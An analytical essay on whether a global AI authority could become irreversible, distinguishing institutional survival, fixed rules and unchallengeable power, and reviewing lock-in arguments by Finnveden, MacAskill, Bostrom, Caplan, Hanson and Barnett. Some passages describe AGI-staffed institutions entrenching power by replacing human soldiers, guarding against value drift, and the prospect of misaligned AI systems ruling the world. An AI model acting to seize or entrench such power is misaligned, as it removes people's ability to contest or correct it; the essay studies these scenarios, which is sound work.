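# What It Means to Call a Global AI Authority Irreversible: Survival, Fixed Rules and Unchallengeable Power

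## Three things "irreversible" can mean for a global authority

A global authority over artificial intelligence (AI) is an international body with a mandate over advanced AI, but its strength could vary widely. The mildest version commonly discussed is an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. A stronger body could license large AI projects or enforce a treaty that bans some of them. The strongest would command its own armed forces or run AI systems more capable than anyone else's.

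Some writers fear that a global AI authority could become irreversible, while others doubt that any institution could, but they often mean different things by the word. It may mean that the authority would go on existing, that nobody could change its rules, or that nobody outside it could stop or replace it. An authority can have any one of these properties without the other two.

### The bodies at issue

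Much of the argument concerns a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines as AI that can do all tasks at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. An authority that controlled such systems could in principle do without human clerks, inspectors and soldiers.

The far end of the range is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world government is only one kind of singleton. Bostrom's examples also include a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart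 and a moral code that enforces itself once enough people follow it. An inspectorate falls far short of this, as does a treaty body that depends on its members for money and troops.

At the start of December 2026, nobody has built an authority with its own force or AI systems, and the weaker versions are still proposals. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes a firmer request, for a framework by next year backed by independent oversight. Two months earlier, Singapore had proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister thought it was too late to ask for a pause and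 instead wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards, according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. For now, the UN offers a platform for coordination, while national governments write and enforce the obligations. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists the power to enforce among the matters "still unsettled". *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and legal personality, describes the efforts to build global institutions as "halting, at best".

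More ambitious designs have been proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that would postpone AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. It lists "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the treaty's costs, but says the current trajectory carries more. Any claim that a strong authority would be permanent is therefore a forecast about an untested body, and it may hold for one design but not another.

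### Three test questions

Institutional survival is the simplest of the three senses. It means that the authority continues to exist, whatever it does and even if it has no influence on anything. A historian could check this by looking for a letterhead, a budget and a staff.

Policy fixity means that nobody can change the body's rules or goals, either in their text or in practice. Practice can change while the text stays the same, since officials may stop enforcing a clause that still stands in the treaty, or a court may read it in a new way. A treaty may also allow amendment but stay unchanged because every member must consent.

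Drafters who want a rule to last can entrench it, which means making it harder to change than ordinary rules. Requiring a two-thirds majority for changes is a mild form of entrenchment, and forbidding amendment outright is the extreme form. Attempts to entrench a rule can fail. In 1861 the United States Congress sent the states the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery within a state. Bryant (2003), in *Stopping Time*, calls it the pro-slavery and "irrevocable" Thirteenth Amendment. Too few states ratified it, and the actual Thirteenth Amendment, ratified four years later, abolished slavery.

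The third sense is unchallengeable power, which means that no person, state or group outside the authority can stop, correct or replace it. If outsiders can do any of these, there is an external check, which may be rival force, refusal to cooperate, loss of funds, court review or exit (a state's withdrawal from the authority, or a person's emigration out of its reach). Bostrom describes how such checks work among states today. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and more flourishing societies may serve as a model for reformers. He points out that none of these protections would operate in a bad singleton.

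Hypothetical examples show that an authority can have some of the three properties without the others. Suppose that forty states found an AI standards secretariat, give it an endowment, then lose interest and stop sending delegates. A staff of nine maintains a website and files an annual report. The office stays open for two centuries because closing it would require a conference that no government wants to organise. The secretariat outlasts most institutions, but its members could rewrite its rules in a single meeting, and any company may ignore it.

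Now suppose a treaty bans AI training above a certain scale. One clause forbids amendment forever, and the authority's staff apply the ban exactly as written. Another clause lets any state leave on six months' notice. The rule is as fixed as drafting and habit can make it, but the authority cannot stop a government from leaving, and if enough governments leave, the authority will cease to exist.

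A third authority has fallen under a ruler who controls its forces and its AI systems. The ruler issues new rules every week, some of which contradict the previous week's. Later, the ruler abolishes the authority out of boredom and governs through an office with a different name. The institution is gone and its rules never lasted more than a week, but no state or person can resist the ruler.

A body with unchallengeable power can protect its existence and its rules from outsiders if it wants to, though not necessarily from internal quarrels or changes of mind. Survival and fixed rules do not by themselves give a body that kind of power. The dormant secretariat cannot use its long life to gain power over anyone, and the ban's fixed text does not stop any state from leaving.

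Writers on AI often mix these senses, sometimes within a page. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that regimes could entrench themselves and last an extremely long time, and a little further on that the constitution of a global government could do the same. These are different worries, because a regime may discard its constitution to stay in office, and a constitution may last longer than any government formed under it.

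Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* combines the three senses more tightly. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, it defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Extreme concentration, in the paper's definition, has three parts: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that actor severely disempowers a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The paper applies the word "entrenchment" to power as well as to rules. The mechanisms it lists belong to different senses of "irreversible". A self-reinforcing lead in AI capability, which rivals can no longer challenge, is a route to unchallengeable power. Values that persist in AI systems after the leader who chose them has died are a form of policy fixity. A society's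 dependence on AI systems for which no alternative remains is closest to institutional survival, since people may keep such a system going even if they dislike it and no ruler forces them to. Combining the senses does little harm in a definition meant to mark out the worst cases, but it does more harm when someone uses the definition to judge a particular treaty, which may carry one of these dangers without the others.

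Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes survival and supremacy but not fixed rules. He writes that a singleton could be a democratic world republic whose inhabitants or their elected representatives decide its goals. Whether such a republic has unchallengeable power depends on whether voters count as part of the government. The republic as a whole has no rival, but its ministers answer to an electorate. If voters count as outside the government, then elections are an external check on it.

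### What a claim of irreversibility has to specify

Even when the sense of "irreversible" is clear, calling a global authority irreversible is incomplete without specifying who cannot reverse it, through what process, at what level of effort or loss, and for how long.

Whether an authority is reversible depends on who is trying to change it. The Monday ruler can reverse everything, while the other eight billion people can reverse nothing. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and his colleagues, describes a subtler version, an institution whose values can change only through certain people's decisions. The paper suggests this could even be desirable if the one route to change were democratic voting or moral reflection. A critic could call such an institution irreversible and a defender could call it reversible while agreeing on every fact about it. People can also be stuck without any ruler, when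 each would prefer a different order but none can switch without the rest.

Most practical disputes about irreversibility are implicitly about how much harm reversal would cause. Almost any institution can be reversed if states are willing to fight a world war. If the authority controls the supply of advanced chips, a state may have a perfect legal right to withdraw and still face ruin if it does. The word "meaningfully" in Stead and Hobbs's definition covers these consequences but gives no measure of them. A skeptic who points to the withdrawal clause and an alarmed reader who points to the consequences of using it are therefore both right.

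Irreversibility also depends on how change might come about. It may come through amendment, withdrawal, a court ruling, quiet non-compliance or revolt, and a rule may resist only some of these. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which some 68,000 people had signed by the count in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls for a prohibition that would end once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. How easily that ban could become permanent depends on who certifies the consensus. If the body enforcing the ban also did the certifying, it would control its own dissolution.

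The literature on irreversibility covers a very wide range of durations. A diplomat may call an arrangement permanent if it is likely to outlast her career. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are interested in lock-in that lasts at least millions of years, though they allow that it may end, as when a civilisation keeps its values for a billion years until it meets aliens. Short periods of control can also add up to a long one. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can expect to hold power for ten years, use those years to secure twenty more, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If such a chain is possible, claims about the next decade and the next million years are harder to separate than they seem. But each extension needs its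 own evidence, because leaders who can hold power for ten years may not be able to secure the next twenty.

A complete claim might be that no group of fewer than ten states could, without a war, end the authority's control of large data centres within fifty years by withdrawing or turning inspectors away. This is clumsy, but people could argue about it with evidence.

### The dispute over "lock-in"

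Most writing on permanence and AI uses the term "lock-in", which roughly means an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is far less open than before. Definitions differ mainly in whether they are based on what anyone is able to change or on how predictable the outcome has become.

Toby Ord's definition is of the first kind. In *The precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's long-term potential, Ord (2020) writes that to lose that potential is to get "locked into a bad set of futures". These futures include extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote him as saying that lock-in occurs when key aspects of civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". *Value lock-in*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's online EA Forum, similarly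 describes values that "can no longer be altered".

These wordings leave out the agent. Finnveden and his co-authors object that someone has to specify which entities count and what options each has, which is often difficult, especially for entities created to disprefer certain changes. Suppose an AI system is built to enforce a constitution and wants nothing else. It controls the amendment procedure but will never use it. The definition doesn't settle whether amendment is possible in this case.

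In a closely related objection, MacAskill argues that defining lock-in as a state society cannot leave excludes powerful agents who shape society in a certain way and simply continue to do so. These agents could change their views and alter everything, but they won't. He counts such cases among the central scenarios the concept ought to cover. That seems right for anyone worried about a world government, since a regime that doesn't want to change is at least as easy to imagine as one that can't.

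Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and a much smaller set of possibilities has non-trivial probability afterwards. Suppose that before a treaty conference a well-informed observer would give each of ten constitutions a ten per cent chance of governing the world in the year 3000, and that after the conference the observer would give one of them ninety-five per cent. The conference was a lock-in event, even if people can still amend the constitution. The probabilities in the definition are those of a hypothetical observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats things like the weather as random.

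The definition is very broad. It covers both human extinction and a scattering of independent space colonies that makes global coordination permanently impossible, which is close to the opposite of a global authority. The three use a narrower term, global value lock-in, for the case that concerns them most. It means that after a certain time all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it.

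They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains willing to change its mind but probably won't. That is a serious gap for anyone judging an institution, because the second society has lost nothing. MacAskill, who thinks theirs is the best definition he knows, adds that it is imprecise, since nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant". He also rejects a third definition, which calls a state locked in if it is very likely to persist. Too loose a notion of persistence includes things that nobody would call lock-in, and too strict a notion excludes a society bound to an endless cycle of boom and bust. In the end he treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence and makes persistent path-dependence his main concept,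 by which he means effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change the expected value of the future.

Outside this circle, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses the word in another sense, defining lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. It models a population in which people and AI systems learn from one another. The critical point is (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, where *N* is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees of trust between humans and AI. In simulations, collective belief converged towards the truth when this product was 0.9, and on a falsehood in every run when it was 1.1. Nobody in the model holds authority or power over anyone else, so its results are not about world government.

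Ord's wording describes unchallengeable power if it means that outsiders cannot change the key aspects of the future, and policy fixity if it means that nobody can, including the rulers. The Monday ruler's world is locked in on the first reading but open to change on the second. The dormant secretariat hardly counts as lock-in on either reading, because it is not a key aspect of the future and would be easy to close.

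The uncertainty definition can apply to any of the three, because whether a body survives, what its rules say and who is in charge may all become predictable. Global value lock-in is narrower and closest to policy fixity, but it also includes rules that their keepers could change and never will. The unamendable ban would qualify if all powerful actors had permanently accepted its principle, even if every government were free to leave on six months' notice. MacAskill says that the persistence of values matters much more to him than whether a particular individual or regime persists.

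Unchallengeable power fits the uncertainty definition least well. MacAskill grants that a global dictatorship need not settle the future, because the dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on what to value. He thinks such reflection is unlikely, though, and still regards the dictatorship's arrival as a clearly path-dependent event. A world under the Monday ruler could count as fairly open under that definition, since no observer can predict next year's rules. But the rules depend on one person's moods, and the people who live under them have no say in how they change.

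## The case that a global authority could become permanent

Fear of a permanent world government is older than the current proposals for AI treaties. The economist Bryan Caplan set out one version on Econlib (2005), in a preview of his chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He wrote about totalitarian states, which demand complete obedience from everyone and enforce it with surveillance and mass violence. The main ones did not last long. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asked whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or the world got lucky. If it was luck, later rulers could learn from these failures.

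### Tyranny without neighbours

Caplan answers that a totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if the next leader is just as committed. But while freer countries exist, the regime cannot keep its future leaders ignorant of them without cutting its elite off from the outside world and falling dangerously behind its rivals. If it allows contact, its next leaders will have seen how much better people live elsewhere. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a summary of Caplan's chapter by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives Nikita Khrushchev's de-Stalinisation as the example.

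A world government would free its rulers from this dilemma, because they would have no rival to keep up with and their successors would have no freer country to compare with their own. Caplan concluded that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and any political move towards world government.

This is mainly a claim about policy fixity. Caplan counts the thaw after Stalin as part of totalitarianism's failure, even though the same party ruled for another 38 years. His argument is therefore compatible with some evidence that seems to contradict it. In *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the political scientist Erica Frantz and her co-author Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 per cent of cases, the regime was still intact through the following year. But a regime can outlive its leader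 and still drop his policies, and a one-year follow-up does not capture slower change.

It is less certain that foreign contact threatens a tyranny. A writer on Econlib (2010) blamed the Soviet collapse on half-hearted communists such as Mikhail Gorbachev, who were not ruthless enough to hold on, and supposed that a Stalin in Gorbachev's place would still be in power. Another Econlib post discusses George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the state forbids ordinary citizens to learn foreign languages. Its author doubted that meeting foreigners would seriously endanger such a state and attributed the ban to the leaders' paranoia. If that is right, having no neighbours would help a tyrant less than Caplan's argument suggests, though succession would matter just as much.

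Robin Hanson, another economist, has a similar worry but does not assume that the government is totalitarian. Governments have grown in scope over the centuries, several near-global empires have arisen in the last few, and states now coordinate through the United Nations and international treaties. Hanson therefore thinks it quite likely that people will soon try a stronger world government. Such a government would face no outside threats, so it could preserve itself more easily than a state can today, even if it did harm and had little interest in improving. A badly run state can lose a war or lose its people to better-run neighbours, but a world government would have no neighbours. In its case against world government, the Cato Institute also argues that people hurt by such a government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

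Hanson's argument is about whether a world government would survive as an institution. Such a government could still change its laws every year or let its citizens vote its leaders out. His argument implies that survival would be easier but not certain, and he expects the first attempt at world government to over-reach and end badly.

History offers only rough tests of what happens to a society without rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention Japan, which suppressed guns almost completely while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. This fits the idea that isolation preserves a policy and contact ends it. *Singleton*, a LessWrong forum post about the risks and benefits of a single world government, lists Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, parts of Chinese history, the heart of the Roman Empire and isolated villages as possible comparisons. Its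 author thinks none of them fits well, because no large, recent democracy has ever been isolated. The author is also unsure whether isolation slows or speeds political change. Without revolutionary France next door, Britain might never have become more democratic in the nineteenth century, or it might have done so faster.

### What AGI would add

Caplan and Hanson both describe governments run by people. In *AGI and Lock-in*, published by Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask what would change if an institution could hand all of its work to AGI. They make three claims, all on the assumption that AGI already exists.

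They assert first that people could preserve a detailed set of values far into the future without losing any information. Writing does this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a digital copy of a human brain or an AGI that had spent a long time learning its founders' views. The founders might want all future decisions to be democratic, a ban on certain weapons to hold, or everybody to revere a particular religion.

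Computers can protect stored information from random damage by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. Suppose each copy of a single bit has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of flipping before the next check. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with five, about once in 100,000. The chance of error falls exponentially as copies are added, so storing information for millions of years need not take an absurd amount of hardware. The calculation fails if one event damages all the copies, such as a meteor strike on the building, so the institution would spread them around the world. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

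Storing values perfectly makes it possible to keep policy fixed, but an institution still has to act on them. The second assertion is that, with enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions that competently and faithfully pursue the stored values. These institutions would stop only if something outside stopped them or if the values themselves required it.

This depends on alignment, the unsolved problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version, because human-level systems would be enough and their values would not have to match the founders' exactly. The institution could also ban competing AI systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own.

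Aligned systems might still drift, because they have to learn about the world and learning may change what they value. The authors suggest several safeguards. The institution could start an unchanged copy of the original system and ask for its judgement when a hard case came up. It could also reset its working systems often, and have copies that knew less about a problem supervise those that knew more. If the drift was random, a majority vote among many slightly different systems would cancel it out.

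Voting among copies helps much less when they all share a weakness. If one argument persuades every copy to abandon the founders' values, adding copies will not help, just as storing data on more disks in the same building will not protect it from a meteor strike. One proposed solution is that a sufficiently conservative institution could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments. It could even halt philosophy altogether, so that its values would survive even if they did not make sense.

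If the second assertion is true, policy would stay fixed in practice as well as in the text. The authors are less sure of this assertion than of the first. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. Failure would not necessarily bring back ordinary politics. If people keep building more capable AI systems without solving alignment, the authors think it more likely that misaligned AI systems would end up ruling the world.

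Third, the authors assert that such an institution could keep pursuing its goals for at least millions of years, and possibly for trillions, if most of the leading military and economic powers jointly founded it and armed it well enough to defend itself. This claim combines institutional survival with unchallengeable power. The authors start from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and ask whether it could keep that dominance, but they do not show how anyone would get the powers to agree to found it.

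The authors cite Ord's estimate that natural events have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. They think an AI civilisation would do much better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills plants, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Biological pandemics would not affect them.

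The authors are especially confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, and alien civilisations might arrive with their own armies. Leaving aliens aside, the authors think it more likely than not that a trillion-year society is possible, and they regard a chance of at least 20 per cent as fairly well supported.

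### Feasible and likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are mostly making claims about what people could build. They do not forecast a million-year government, and they allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders could never change.

People might have reasons to try to make a global authority permanent. AGI could speed up research and politics so much that leaders would see several lifetimes' worth of upheaval in a few years, and they might want far more stable institutions to survive it. States that don't trust one another might jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise, then arm those systems to enforce it. This would solve an old problem of diplomacy, since no party could later go back on its word. An authority founded this way could start as a sensible peace agreement.

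They also point out that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1 per cent a year, the probability is about 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99 per cent after five thousand. This argument depends on the chance staying fixed. If it starts at 0.1 per cent a year but halves every century, the probability never rises above about 18 per cent. They reply that a world where such states have become permanently very unlikely must already have stabilised in some minimal way. That may be true, but somebody who fears a global authority would welcome a world where one had become permanently unlikely. The argument supports lock-in of some kind, but not irreversibility in any of the three senses in particular.

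### Four causes of collapse, and how each might end

The obvious objection is that every government so far has fallen or changed a great deal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman respond that sovereign states have been unstable for four reasons, each of which might stop applying.

Foreign intervention is the simplest threat to a regime. The Aztec empire lasted for about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it, and Germany's defeat in the Second World War ended Hitler's Reich. The paper also includes gentler influence, such as the effect of richer and happier societies on Soviet party members. None of this could happen to a government that covered the whole world. We can learn little from the absence of a world government so far, the paper adds, because one has not been technologically feasible for very long. The end of foreign intervention would by itself help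 an authority survive and remove one external check, but checks from inside its territory would remain.

The second cause is ageing and death. Authoritarian leaders die and their successors may see things differently, while in democracies each generation brings new opinions. Medicine might end human ageing, and AGI systems would not age. It is unclear how much this matters. Caplan thought succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. He put the average rule at roughly twelve years and found that dictators mostly lose power to the dangerous people around them.

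An end to ageing may add little to a dictator's time in power by itself, but a great deal in combination with other changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that a ruler's risk of losing power is the same every year. An average rule of twelve years then means a yearly risk of about 8.3 per cent. Without ageing, the average rises by four years to sixteen and the yearly risk falls to about 6.3 per cent, so ageing accounts for only about two percentage points. If reliable AI guards removed every threat except ageing, the average rule would rise to 48 years. If ageing were removed too, the rule would never end in this model. The averages also don't show differences between dictators, and the unusual ones who already have very firm control would gain the most from not ageing.

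This argument supports different senses of irreversibility depending on whether the ruler or only the ruler's goals survive. An ageless dictator would keep power but might change policy often. An AGI system that carried on a dead founder's goals would instead keep policy fixed.

New technology, the third cause, has changed what people value and who holds power. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop causing such changes once people had invented every major technology. The authors think this could happen much earlier, because a coalition with overwhelming power and as many loyal AI agents as it wanted would not lose to a weak faction just because an invention suited that faction's values better. This argument concerns unchallengeable power, and it again assumes that the coalition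 is already dominant.

The last cause is internal rebellion. Sometimes soldiers or police launch a coup, or stand aside and let one succeed. AI systems that shared the regime's goals could prevent this by replacing them. Other rebellions succeed despite resistance from the regime's supporters, but a large enough gap in power between the government and the population would prevent these too. Of the four arguments, this is the most direct one for unchallengeable power, because it explains how an authority might stop depending on human cooperation.

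The authors offer their four causes, which they do not claim are exhaustive, to show that past instability is weak evidence that stability will always be impossible. This conclusion is modest and, I think, hard to deny.

Some people who accept these mechanisms still think the outcome unlikely. 80,000 Hours' overview of stable totalitarianism describes how AI might help a regime overcome outside competition, internal resistance and succession, but puts the chance of this outcome over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. It gives a dictator who had the means and tried only a 5 per cent chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.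 Both 80,000 Hours and Caplan admit that their overall estimates are guesses, and the two may not conflict because they cover different periods and different outcomes.

### From enforcing a pause to policing the world

Caplan also wrote that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for creating a world government, and that those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". Matthew Barnett applied a similar worry to AI in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the same online debate, agreed with him that the global government needed to enforce a pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

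Barnett argues that countries would be tempted to break a pause on AI. Governments have tried several times to get rid of tax havens and failed, because a country that sets low taxes attracts capital from the others. AI could be worth far more than that, and Barnett thinks a country that broke a pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He concludes that a long pause would need very strong global coordination and probably a world government, which might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

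He then argues that this government would have to watch individuals as well as states, because training advanced AI will become cheap. He infers from an estimate of the human brain's computation that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the number a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete in about 32 years. In 2023 he put the price of that much computation at around $1 million.

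The price is plausible for its time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a 2022 rental price of about $10 an hour for eight chips that together perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, 10²⁴ operations would cost between roughly $280,000 and $2.8 million. That much computation may not be enough to train a human-level system, because Barnett's figure leaves out the very long evolutionary process that produced the structure a human brain starts life with.

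His forecast combines two trends. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and by one estimate for computer vision, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every nine months. If both rates held, matching the result of a $1 million training run from 2023 would cost about $80,000 to $100,000 in 2025 and $22,000 to $31,000 in 2026. Most of the fall comes from algorithms, since cheaper computation alone would only reduce the 2026 cost to $350,000 to $500,000.

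These figures for 2025 and 2026 are extrapolated from Barnett's rates, not observed prices. The algorithmic rate is the weaker of the two because it comes from a single field and, as Barnett notes, carries wide uncertainty. A better test would compare the cost of reaching the same level of ability in 2023 and in 2026. The leading companies' budgets are not a substitute for this test, because a company may spend more each year on its most ambitious model while last year's abilities get cheaper for everyone else.

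If the trends hold, a ban on chips would delay progress for only a limited time. Barnett imagines an international ban that raises the cost of producing hardware by 1,000 per cent, and estimates that a decade of ordinary hardware progress could cancel out the increase. His rates imply that improving algorithms would shorten this to about two years. An authority would therefore have to stop people from finding better algorithms, which they often do through small experiments and papers shared online. Barnett thinks this would require unprecedented global monitoring and a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily consider free speech. He quotes a scenario of Bostrom's in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that uploads footage for machines to interpret and officers to review.

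The argument is that a lasting pause would require something close to unchallengeable power, since a single defector could defeat it. But this does not show that the authority would have such power. Barnett acknowledges that his point about coordination can be read either as a reason to think an indefinite pause is infeasible or as a warning about its consequences. On the first reading, cheap training would make the authority weak, and somebody would eventually break the ban. Only on the second would people succeed in building a police state to prevent this. Belrose thinks both that a pause that achieves its advocates' aims is unlikely and that it would be harmful if it happened.

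Barnett's conclusion is tentative. He says that a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, and that the answer depends on how well humanity can coordinate. He does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He agrees that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

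He also does not assume that the police state would last forever. His last worry is what would remain after governments lifted the pause. He notes that East and West Germany had similar political cultures before the country was divided, yet decades after reunification East Germans are still substantially more likely to vote for socialist politicians. A society that had lived under global surveillance might likewise remain distrustful and corrupt long after the authority, its rules and its power were gone, and that harm could be very hard to undo.

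## The case that no global authority could last, and the record of institutions

Robin Hanson fears that a world government would be hard to remove, but he doubts that its rulers could fix its values permanently. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he responds to the argument that AGI would make permanent rule possible. He says that an organisation can last forever without keeping the same values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations seem to him "roughly immortal", yet their values often change greatly. People change their values within a single lifetime. Software doesn't die of old age, but its values often change too, and Hanson says it "consistently rots".

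### Long lives and changing values

Hanson treats an institution's survival as separate from both the permanence of its policies and its power. Until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time, so a world of immortal beings could still be full of rivals. MacAskill's argument requires a power that somehow keeps its values stable, takes over the world and imposes its will everywhere. Hanson sees only one scenario that might produce such a power, and he thinks it is unlikely. In that scenario, which AI writers call "foom", a single AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the whole of humanity.

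Someone could share all of Hanson's doubts about foom and still worry about a global authority created by agreement among most of the leading powers, the route that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

His examples are also uneven, since companies are far from immortal. In *The mortality of companies*, Hamilton, West and colleagues examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found that an old company was about as likely to disappear in the following year as a young one. The paper explains that some researchers had expected old companies to do worse, either because they accumulate rules and stale relationships or because they adapt to conditions that later change. A global authority could suffer from both problems. If firms die as well as change, skeptics have a stronger case than Hanson gave them.

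The software comparison is harder to assess. Even a perfectly preserved program stops working well when the machines, file formats and users around it change. Finnveden and his co-authors think a dominant institution could keep its surroundings from changing, which would remove this cause of decay but also prevent many other changes. Hanson also rejects the idea that an AGI's values would be kept in a separate part of the system, unaffected by what the rest of it learned. He says there are many good reasons to doubt this, but he does not give them in the review.

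One critic of "immortal" groups, writing in an online discussion, separates three questions that people often conflate. The first is whether some lock-in of values will happen soon after human labour becomes obsolete, and the critic finds the strong form plausible but unlikely. The second is whether another century of research on AI alignment would make lock-in more likely, and the critic thinks it probably would, though only slightly. The third is whether making lock-in more likely in that way would be good. The critic is uncertain but leans towards no, partly because such a long delay might restrict innovation and let institutions decay on a large scale. So someone can doubt that any group will rule forever and still oppose a policy because it would make long rule easier.

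Hanson also thinks a global power could make values stable, but not permanently. MacAskill wants humanity to keep its options open and perhaps reflect for centuries before making irreversible choices, and he suggests international norms that would stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson objects that any central power able to limit competition between countries could itself bring about the stable values MacAskill fears. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He doesn't expect the result to last forever, because he thinks aliens would arrive to compete with our civilisation in roughly a billion years. That would be too late to help most people living under a bad world government.

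### Overreach

Hanson also argues that a world government would disappoint its subjects. He thinks organisations suffer from "empire bias", roughly a tendency to take on more than they can run well, and that a world government would suffer from it more than most. It would promise too much and leave people visibly worse off. Outside threats often unite a country's people, and a world government would face none, so it would inspire less loyalty and more local complaints. Hanson expects its leaders to underestimate how serious those complaints were. He imagines many people vowing "never again" after it failed.

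Hanson doesn't estimate whether this loss of loyalty would outweigh the protection of having no neighbours, and he doesn't claim that every world government must fail. He advises those who want one to first improve how people govern large organisations, because a later and better attempt would be more likely to last.

The evidence for empire bias is indirect. Larger countries have larger integrated markets, which should make them more efficient, but they don't seem to be more efficient overall. This suggests that their governments waste the advantage. That is a reason to expect trouble in a government that runs taxation, policing and trade for eight billion people, but it has much less bearing on an inspectorate with a few hundred staff and one task.

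The authority could also decay from within. Its leaders could split into factions over who commands its forces or controls its budget. If people stopped seeing it as legitimate, officials might quietly stop carrying out orders. Errors in its AI systems could spread through every office that ran the same software before anyone noticed.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates farming states in the Old World, and suggests what can happen to a state that has outgrown its enemies. Unless a neighbour annexes it first, each state's population grows until there are more members of the elite than positions for them, and then the state collapses. This takes around 500 years if the land starts out nearly empty, but only about 200 years for the states that follow, because they begin with more people. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapsed, and growing neighbours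 annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals strong enough to invade them, but all of them collapsed from within, and their size did not make them last correspondingly longer.

That is close to what Hanson would predict, but it follows largely from the model's assumptions, since every farming state in it has the same internal cause of collapse. The model does show that a state can be safe from conquest and still fall. An authority staffed by AI systems might not have a surplus of ambitious nobles, but it might have other weaknesses that no one has modeled.

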